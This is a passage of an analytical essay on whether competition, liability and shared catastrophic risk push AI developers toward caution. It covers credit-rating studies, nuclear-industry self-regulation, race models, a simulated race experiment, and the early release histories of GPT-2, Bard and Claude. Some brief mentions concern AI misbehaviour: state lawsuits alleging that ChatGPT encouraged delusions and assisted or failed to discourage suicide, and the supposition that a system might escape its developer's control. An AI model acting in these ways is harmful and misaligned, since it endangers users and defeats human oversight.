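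Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used data from 1995 to 2006 to compare industries where Fitch gained a lot of market share with industries where it gained less. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings in industries and years where Fitch had a larger share, but the effect was modest. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, their ratings of companies were higher by the equivalent of one step for one company in five, or about one in nine after allowing for differences between individual companies. For individual bonds, the figure was one in 17.

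The effect on accuracy looks larger. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely, and the ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict anyway. They predicted defaults from companies' accounts, and this worked no worse in the industries where Fitch was strong. Companies probably weren't shopping around for the most lenient agency either, because Moody's and S&P rated essentially all public American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid.

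The claim that competition lowers the quality of credit ratings is plausible but not settled. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. But HKUST (2023) describes an international study, by its professors Mingyi Hung and Shiheng Wang and their colleagues, in which global agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power.

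Competition probably doesn't make firms less careful in every business. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which it made stock analysts more accurate. Investors who use analysts' recommendations pay for them, if indirectly, and soon find out whether a forecast was right. Errors in a bond's rating can take longer to show, since the bond may take ten or twenty years to mature. Some competition is also necessary for reputation to matter, because customers can't leave a company without an alternative.

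Like the analysts, AI developers have customers who pay them directly and notice quickly if a model is bad at its job. But the severe failures that worry people most are rare, as bond defaults are for the rating agencies, and a careless developer may go years without one. An outside auditor that developers choose and pay would have the same conflict of interest as the agencies.

Growth didn't clearly make the credit rating agencies more careful. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, so it had more future business to lose, but it also had more to gain by pleasing issuers. Becker and Milbourn point out that if a boom is temporary, the immediate gain from pleasing issuers grows faster than the value of the future business at risk. Rotemberg and Saloner's model of price wars has the same logic.

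### A company can only lose what it has

Courts might punish harm to outsiders if customers won't. A company that expects to pay for all the damage it causes has the right incentive to prevent it, whoever the victims are. But it may not have enough money to pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how a potential injurer's incentives change when its assets are smaller than the harm it could do.

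Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could release a model early, with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost to society is $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If releasing early brings in an extra $2 billion, the developer gains $1 billion on average while society as a whole loses $8 billion.

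The next table keeps the 1 per cent chance and changes the size of the disaster.

| Damage if the disaster happens | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

If a developer can pay at most $100 billion in damages, liability gives it enough reason to prevent harms up to that amount, but it will spend too little on preventing larger ones. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and $3 billion of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would save society $5 billion on average, but it would save the developer only $500 million, which is less than the testing costs.

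The developer's expected loss halves again if victims have only an even chance, rather than a certainty, of proving who caused the disaster. But a developer worth $1 trillion would bear the whole $10 billion in this example and wouldn't release early for $2 billion. Developers become easier to deter as they become more valuable, as long as the damage they could do doesn't grow faster than their value.

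Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects developers to discount liability for catastrophes for this reason. One proposed remedy is to punish near misses, which are more common than disasters and leave the company able to pay. But if a near miss had a 10 per cent chance of happening, courts would have to award about $90 billion for each one to bring the developer's expected loss up to $10 billion. Thomas also objects that lawmakers or judges would first have to define a near miss for a technology that changes faster than the law does.

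Another remedy is to require companies to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this tends to make companies more careful if insurers can see how careful each one is, because careless companies then pay higher premiums. If insurers can't see this, the requirement makes companies less careful, because the insurer covers the damage and a careless company pays the same premium as everyone else.

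Insurers have struggled to tell how careful companies are about computer security. Thomas describes decades of failure followed by some recent success, mostly from making clients adopt familiar precautions such as installing software updates promptly. An insurer could probably do something similar for AI by refusing to cover the worst practices. Judging whether a new frontier model is safe is much harder, and the developer knows far more about the model than the insurer does.

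Insurers also dislike very large risks. According to Thomas, the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. A policy that size would add 0.5 per cent to what the $100 billion developer could pay.

### When rivals share a reputation

Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which company made the product. If they don't, one company's carelessness harms every company in the industry. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that whole industries often suffer when they fail to regulate themselves, and that this tempts each company to let the others do the work.

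Suppose an accident at any of ten equal companies would cost the industry $100 million in lost trust, or $10 million per company. If one company could prevent an accident of its own by spending $20 million, doing so would leave the industry $80 million better off but the company $10 million worse off. Each company would therefore want a rule that makes all ten take precautions, but would also want to be exempt from it.

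American nuclear power companies found a way to enforce such a rule. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they feared that another accident at any plant could close all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. By the end of 1979, the companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

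The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each plant about every two years, with teams that include staff from other companies' plants. It doesn't publish the plants' grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums. The companies also have a reason to watch each other because federal law requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

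The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left the following year. It is hard to say how much INPO could have achieved at Peach Bottom without the shutdown. Reactors did become more reliable in the decade after Three Mile Island, but the commission was tightening its own rules at the same time, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO.

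In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. The trade association for American chemical companies responded to the industry's poor public image with a programme called Responsible Care, which Lenox dates to 1989. Members promised to follow codes of good practice on safety and pollution, but in its early years the programme had no outside inspectors and no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

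In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared pollution by members of a chemical industry trade association with pollution by other chemical companies. They found no evidence that members were reducing pollution faster, and some evidence that they were reducing it more slowly. They concluded that even a powerful trade association has trouble controlling its members without explicit sanctions.

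One likely reason is that companies with something to hide gain the most from a badge of good conduct. If nobody checks, a dirty company gets the same badge as a clean one with less effort, and the clean one has less reason to stay clean. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful often have outsiders check compliance. He adds that, according to a federal report, the research on Responsible Care helped the programme improve.

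The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had an advantage because American power companies in the 1980s were mostly local monopolies. A plant that spent an extra month on repairs didn't lose customers to the plant in the next state, and companies could share what they knew about safety without helping a competitor. Chemical companies and AI developers lack this advantage because they compete with others in their own industries.

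Frontier developers also have a shared body, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates some of their work on managing risk. When Thomas wrote in April 2026, every major developer except xAI belonged to it. But membership was voluntary, and the Forum had no legal authority or government supervisor, so it resembled early Responsible Care more than INPO. Thomas wants Congress to make membership compulsory and let the Forum fine companies and suspend their models, with a government agency having the final say. That might well work better, but a company that complies to avoid a fine isn't restraining itself in the sense that matters here.

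AI developers' reputations may also depend less on one another than nuclear companies' did. A serious accident might turn the public against all AI developers, as nuclear companies feared would happen in their industry. But after a smaller accident, rivals have a strong incentive to present the problem as one company's fault and quickly offer its customers a replacement.

### What has happened after AI incidents

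Economists have decades of event studies on fraud and pollution but nothing comparable for frontier AI. Such studies will be hard to produce. For most of the time since ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are publicly traded, but they are so large that the effect of most incidents would be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in their share prices.

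An incident that cost a $2 trillion company $1 billion would lower its value by 0.05 per cent. If its shares typically move by 1.5 per cent a day for unrelated reasons, a researcher would need about 3,600 such incidents to detect an average effect that small. Armour and colleagues had 40 cases, and could detect a pattern only because the effect on companies that had harmed their customers was about 50 times larger.

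The best-known market reaction to an AI mistake is misleading as evidence that reputation makes firms careful. On 8 February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after people noticed that an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard, contained an error about a space telescope. Nobody was hurt, and the error can't have been worth anything like that much. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and investors seem to have taken Bard's error as a sign that Google was behind. Google had been cautious with chatbots partly out of fear for its reputation, and investors punished it for looking slow. A company that learns from this will check its advertisements, but it will also try to move faster.

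Evidence on usage is no better, because demand for AI has grown so fast that a developer could lose many customers over an incident and still end the month with more than it started with. A convincing study would follow the same customers before and after the incident and compare them with customers of a rival that had none. On hiring, the main evidence is still testimony from people with a stake in the answer, such as Amodei. A better test would compare how often candidates accept a developer's offers before and after a safety scandal, but only the developers have that information.

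Insurance premiums could eventually provide the clearest evidence, because they are estimates of risk by outsiders who lose money if they set them too low. If a developer with better safeguards paid noticeably less for the same cover, it would have a financial reason to be careful, as defenders of the self-interest argument hope. There is no good public evidence yet that this happens for frontier developers.

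Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. It says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

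The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, and it is too early to know what the suits will cost OpenAI or what it will change because of them. If it does add safeguards, the effect of the lawsuits will be hard to separate from the effects of bad publicity, new laws and its staff's own consciences.

Most of the alleged victims are ChatGPT users or their families, so reputation and liability should both push OpenAI to be careful in these cases. The victims can say which product they used, lawyers can read the conversations, and OpenAI can afford to pay damages. None of this would hold for a disaster that began with a stolen or misused model, hurt people who had never heard of the developer, and cost more than the developer was worth.

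## Does a shared risk of catastrophe make rivals hold back?

A polluting company's shareholders can keep most of their money after a spill, but a disaster that ended the whole AI industry would end the reckless developer's profits along with everyone else's, even if nobody caught that developer, sued it or stopped buying from it. This is the strongest version of the self-interest argument, and economists built several models to test it in 2025 and 2026.

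Modelling an AI race this way goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build AI first, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The risk of disaster depends on the winning team's precautions. Each team chooses only once, so none can respond to what a rival does. In some newer models, firms can watch each other and change course.

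### Racing ahead of safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each can develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below this safety threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good.

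Racing raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Both firms discount future profit at rate *r*. Instead of racing, they can pace, which means developing at speed *g* so that capabilities never get ahead of safety.

The danger may grow as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number. The effective hazard, λ, is the constant risk per period that would make racing worth exactly as much to the firms as it is with the changing risk. If two firms start level at the safety threshold and each earns 1 per period, the value today of all their future profit is:

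- if both race forever, 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)
- if both pace forever, 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

Both do better by pacing when λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by going slower.

A firm has less to gain from slowing down if its rival will race regardless. If it is ahead, slowing down can remove the danger for a while, but the firm gives up its own growth and still faces all of its rival's. It gains from slowing only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α.

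| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff doesn't depend on the firms being forgiving. Fudenberg and Koh show that when racing is a credible threat, firms that threaten to race forever after any breach can sustain permanent pacing only if both value pacing at least as much as racing.

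In their main example, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5. These values give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. If one period lasts ten years, racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 per cent, the firms discount at 30 per cent, and the effective hazard is 9 per cent a year.

If two firms are level and pace forever, each gets 0.400, or four years' worth of current profit. If they race, each gets 0.345. When one firm is at the safety threshold and its rival is a year of full-speed development behind, the leader can slow down until the rival catches up. The value of slowing down depends on what the rival does next.

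| Leader | Rival, once it has caught up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Never catches up | 0.345 |
| Slows down | Keeps racing | 0.340 |
| Slows down | Paces too | 0.370 |

Slowing down alone is only a small mistake. On these numbers, a leader should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to do the same, compared with 80 per cent in Grace's stag hunt.

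A longer lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. If it were more than about three years ahead, it would do better by racing forever than by slowing down, even if it knew that the rival would also slow down after catching up, because it would lose too much by letting the rival catch up. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a careful company will take the lead and then use it to slow everyone down.

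The cutoffs are also less reassuring than they look. In the example, permanent pacing can't last if the effective hazard is below 5 per cent a year, yet a steady risk at that level adds up to a 39 per cent chance of disaster within a decade. Firms accept such odds because they stand to lose only future profit, which they discount heavily. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

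Pacing also becomes harder if the firms start too late. Once capabilities exceed the safety threshold, a pause doesn't remove the danger until safety catches up. If the risk above the threshold were a constant 9 per cent a year, both firms would rather keep racing than pause for more than about 15 months.

Firms are more likely to pace themselves when safety research advances faster and when they are more patient. But if the danger grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, they may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

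### Models that rivals can't see

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival can't easily tell how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh therefore extend their analysis to include a delay between building a model and deploying it. During that delay, a firm that has promised to pace can secretly race and build up a lead. It keeps that lead even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

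The next table applies their formula to the example above, assuming that the risk above the safety threshold is constant.

| Risk per year above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing can't last |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

If the danger is great enough, it deters cheating even if rivals do nothing to deter it. At lower risks, pacing depends on detecting cheating quickly, as a price cartel does. But nobody knows which row of the table describes frontier AI.

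Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, track it from inside. But their model may understate the problem of secrecy, because it assumes that AI systems earn nothing and endanger nobody until they are deployed. A real system could help its developer build the next one, or escape the developer's control, before the public had heard of it.

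The firms in the model also agree about the danger. If they disagreed, one optimistic firm could start a race that the other considers terrible. Suppose one firm thought that racing carried a risk of 9 per cent a year and the other thought 4 per cent. The second would race, and the first would do best to race too, because its estimate is still below the upper cutoff of 10 per cent.

The model also leaves out other developers. In practice, two firms that agreed to pace themselves would have to worry about a third that hadn't, much as the vitamin C cartel had to worry about Chinese producers. And the model assumes that safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they can't move faster by spending more on safety.

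### Waiting for the other firm to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an agreement to pause would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask how much each firm has to know about the other.

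In this earlier model, a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can end, because each knows that once the danger is high enough, its own decision to stop will lead the other to stop too.

That reasoning fails when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Stopping first may then achieve little, so both can race until disaster is certain. Even if they would notice fairly quickly, each firm would prefer to stop second, so they may go somewhat further than they would if they noticed instantly.

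Trust matters as well. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be what game theorists call a "crazy" type, one that will never stop whatever the risk. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster, even if both are sensible. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

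Better monitoring doesn't always make rivals more likely to hold back. If a firm can see quickly that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is moderate, faster detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and restores it only when detection becomes faster still.

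### Can a disaster be too big to matter?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on whether rivals race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work that people can. The rivals may be countries as well as companies.

Suppose that the first of two developers to deploy AGI gains 10 if it works, and the other gets nothing. There is a 20 per cent chance that it goes wrong, in which case each loses 100. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. That's a bad gamble, but if the rival is certain to deploy anyway, waiting is worth −20. If each would lose 1,000 instead, the figures become −192 and −200. Deploying first is better by 8 in both cases, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same whoever deploys first.

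Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite a negative expected value, and shows that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. It grows because a worse disaster gives more deployments a negative expected value without giving either player a reason to hold back.

The argument depends heavily on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival deploys with probability *q*, waiting is worth −20*q*, and deploying is better only when *q* is above 60 per cent. With the larger disaster, *q* has to be above 96 per cent. So a bigger disaster deters a player that thinks its own restraint might prevent it, but not one that has already decided nothing it does will change the danger.

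This largely explains why RAND, an American research organisation, reached a more hopeful result in a two-player model of the same race. As Tan describes it, mutual restraint is stable in RAND's model if the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. RAND's players choose whether to race before the race has begun, so each can still hope that the other will hold back, whereas Tan's are already racing. Even so, RAND thought that the incentives would continue to favour faster development.

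Tan also expects smaller disasters, or "warning shots", to fail as deterrents, because the winner would still take everything. That seems too strong, because a serious accident could make each side think the other less likely to deploy, and a small change in *q* can be decisive when the possible disaster is enormous.

Sharing the prize would remove the reason to hurry. If the winner in the example had to give the loser half, deploying and waiting would each be worth −16. Tan's other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. In the two-player model, the liability would have to reach twice each player's loss, and no company could pay that for a disaster on this scale.

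### Does it help to have fewer rivals?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a conclusion close to Tan's by a different argument. Its model is the one UChicago Harris described, in which speed and safety compete for the same resources. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but in a larger market they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

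In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer from a catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita adds that this may be why some executives call for regulation while spending billions on what they want regulated.

In this model, splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Polborn (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, a lone developer is the safest, but two rivals can be more reckless than five.

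The earlier result arises because a small advantage adds less to a player's chance of winning when there are more players. With *N* evenly matched players, the increase from slightly looser restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*². This is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five, because a small edge is more likely to decide the contest against one rival than against four.

Polborn also assumes that the danger depends only on the least careful player. Once that player has set the level of risk, extra care by the others makes nobody safer and reduces their own chance of winning, so they all take the same risk. The players in this model differ in how much they would risk to win, but only the most reckless one's preferences affect the result. If AI works like this, a careful developer can't make the world safer just by being careful.

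In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead assumes that every company adds to the danger, so one company's restraint reduces it somewhat. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable.

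| | Share of computing spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company holds back, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | – | 57% |
| All three follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Extreme restraint by one company achieves only 27 per cent of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. The other two do slow down somewhat, but Gan finds that if winning were worth less compared with what each company would have anyway, a little restraint by one would make the others speed up.

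Gan's model also shows that the shared danger gives each company only a weak incentive to delay. The industry as a whole loses very little from a month's delay, so under a common rule another month would be worthwhile if it cut the cumulative risk by just 0.25 points, on a scale where 100 is roughly one expected catastrophe. A company acting alone would need a cut of 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates and fears losing the prize.

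These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of arriving early so that racing companies would spend half their computing on capabilities. The model therefore can't be used to predict whether companies will race that fast. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule still reduces the risk to about 4 per cent, but a company acting alone would accept a month's delay for a cut of 1.7 percentage points.

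Racing companies respond to more safety research by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit. In the main version of the model, raising the share of computing used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule, the chance with that much safety research would be about 4 per cent. If the model is right, an agreement that covers audits and safety work but not speed would leave most of the danger.

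Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and the race would slow to its pace under the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would also read what they published.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two companies to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. This calculation assumes that the danger at any given speed is the same however many companies there are. If each extra company adds a danger of its own, individual companies may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried. So the three models don't settle whether merging AI companies would make them more careful. That depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the most reckless company or from all of them together.

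### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

The industry would survive some AI disasters. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms, each with a system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now or take time to test it. If a released system proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm.

The first-mover advantage in this model can lead a firm to release early simply because it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

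Suppose each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and releasing before testing costs a firm 3.6 on average in the first year. If the systems are safe, two firms that launch at the same time go on to earn 7 each. If only one launches early, it goes on to earn 11 and the other 2. The expected payoffs are as follows, with firm A's first.

| | B tests first | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
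| **A tests first** | 5.6, 5.6 | 1.6, 5.2 |
| **A releases early** | 5.2, 1.6 | 2.0, 2.0 |

Neither firm wants to release early if the other is testing. But if A expects B to release early, A should too, because 2.0 is better than 1.6. Both would then lose most of what they could have earned by waiting. (The numbers are invented, but the game is another stag hunt, like Grace's.)

In the same model, firms also have a selfish reason to hold back. If two systems are built in similar ways, a firm can learn from its rival's early release whether its own system is likely to be safe, while the rival takes the risk of going first. When private testing reveals little, each firm may wait for the other. Choi and colleagues find that this can leave the firms too cautious for their own good, because they would earn more in total if both released early and learned from it.

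Which effect dominates depends on the risk. For a given first-mover advantage, firms release too early when the chance of an unsafe system is fairly low. When the chance is higher, too few firms release early. When it is high enough, no firm releases early, which is also what the firms would choose if they acted as one.

This is one of the better arguments for self-restraint, since it doesn't depend on trust, an agreement or a conscience. But it only works if firms can observe failures and reverse them. A company can learn from a rival's embarrassing chatbot, but not from a rival's system that escapes control and can't be switched off. Similarity between AI systems can also discourage caution. If a rival's system is probably safe whenever a firm's own is, the firm has more to lose by launching second, and Choi and colleagues find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely.

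### What people do in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people compete online in pairs, playing companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

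A winner who had chosen unsafe development could still lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The table shows what a player would expect to earn in an average race of nine rounds if both players stuck to one choice.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
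| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, playing unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player does best to match the rival's choice. That includes playing unsafe against an unsafe rival, because a player who is sure to lose the race has almost nothing to protect by being careful.

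Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 (they added the 10 per cent group later), and that people who disliked risk would play more safely in general. The results supported neither prediction. The first may have failed partly because the games at 60 and 90 per cent have the same basic structure, so the right choice in both depends on what the rival does.

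The clearest of the other patterns was that people copied their rivals. When a player was level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. But this result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' opening moves. The effect of being ahead also disappeared for players who had just made an unsafe choice.

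Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns after their predictions had failed, so other researchers need to test them on new players. They also warn that the patterns don't prove one move caused the next.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about shared catastrophe is that only a winner or a tied player could suffer the setback. The loser was safe, whereas a race that might kill everyone endangers the loser as much as the winner. The experiment supports the models' assumption that people respond to their rivals' conduct, but it can't show whether a shared disaster would have restrained them.

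Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the race with AI language models as the players. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study. Over the first five rounds, people had made unsafe choices 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

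A rival's previous move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. The best predictor was the distance between the players for GPT-5-nano and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. In races with three to five players, having more competitors didn't consistently make the models either more or less reckless.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. In another test, changing which letter stood for the safe option altered the model's choices, although the game was the same. Simulated races between language models are therefore poor evidence about what the people who run AI companies would do.

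## What did AI developers do when caution cost them ground?

Real developers have faced choices like those in the simulated races since at least 2019, when OpenAI built a language model that it thought people might misuse.

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user typed. In one demonstration, researchers wrote two sentences about scientists finding unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 wrote the rest of the news report, including quotations from an invented biologist. It also repeated itself and wandered off the subject, and it sometimes described fires under water, according to a 2026 profile of Amodei on the Chinese news site Ifeng. OpenAI still worried that people would use it to mass-produce falsehoods, so it published only a small version at first. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen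 no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI lost very little by this caution. It had no product to sell until 2020, so no rival could take its customers, and headlines about a text generator too dangerous to release made the company better known. Two young researchers from Brown University published a copy of the largest model in August, so a much longer delay would have protected nobody. OpenAI's staff seem to have wanted to set an example for later and more dangerous models, which is closer to conscience than to self-interest. OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and sold access to it, so holding the model back now made money and was no longer a sacrifice.

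### Google waits, then hurries

Google is a harder test because it had a large business to protect. In 2021 it demonstrated LaMDA, a chatbot that could hold an open-ended conversation, but it limited public access to small trials. Two of LaMDA's engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left that year to start a chatbot company after executives refused to release their work.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff that wrong answers from a chatbot would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's, so Google had to move more conservatively. By January, according to the New York Times, Google was planning to "recalibrate" the amount of risk it would accept when releasing AI. It announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February and opened it to the public on 21 March, less than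 four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg reported in April that one employee who tested Bard had called it a pathological liar, and that a manager had overruled staff who thought it wasn't ready. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

Google had built a chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT existed, and it may have lost almost nothing by holding it back at first. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for search advertisements, so Google had reasons to wait that involved both its revenue and its reputation. Self-interest explains this case better than any other here. Once ChatGPT was out, investors thought Google was behind because it had waited quietly, and Google gave up its caution within months.

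### The first Claude

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei said the company had an early version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it, for fear of starting an arms race. It released Claude in March 2023. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he thought "probably the world gained a few months" and said the decision had a clear business cost.

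Anthropic probably did give something up by holding Claude back. ChatGPT became the name most people knew, and OpenAI got the users and attention that an earlier Claude might have attracted. But Anthropic's restraint lasted only until a competitor released a chatbot. Amodei has said that the company felt free to join the race once it had started. That is consistent with aiming not to start a race, but it means the restraint could protect the public only while no competitor had a similar product and fewer doubts about releasing it.

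Amodei was recalling a decision from more than three years earlier that reflects well on his company. Anthropic gave a similar account in March 2023, though with a different emphasis. It wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research, and that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. Anthropic was a young company and may also have lacked the chips and staff to serve millions of users. If competitors heard about the model, keeping it from the public would have slowed them less than Amodei hopes.

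Anthropic recovered any ground it lost by delaying. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, a magazine profile, puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public that November. This supports Askell and colleagues' point that late entrants can sometimes catch up, though one success doesn't prove that delay does little harm.

### Less time to test

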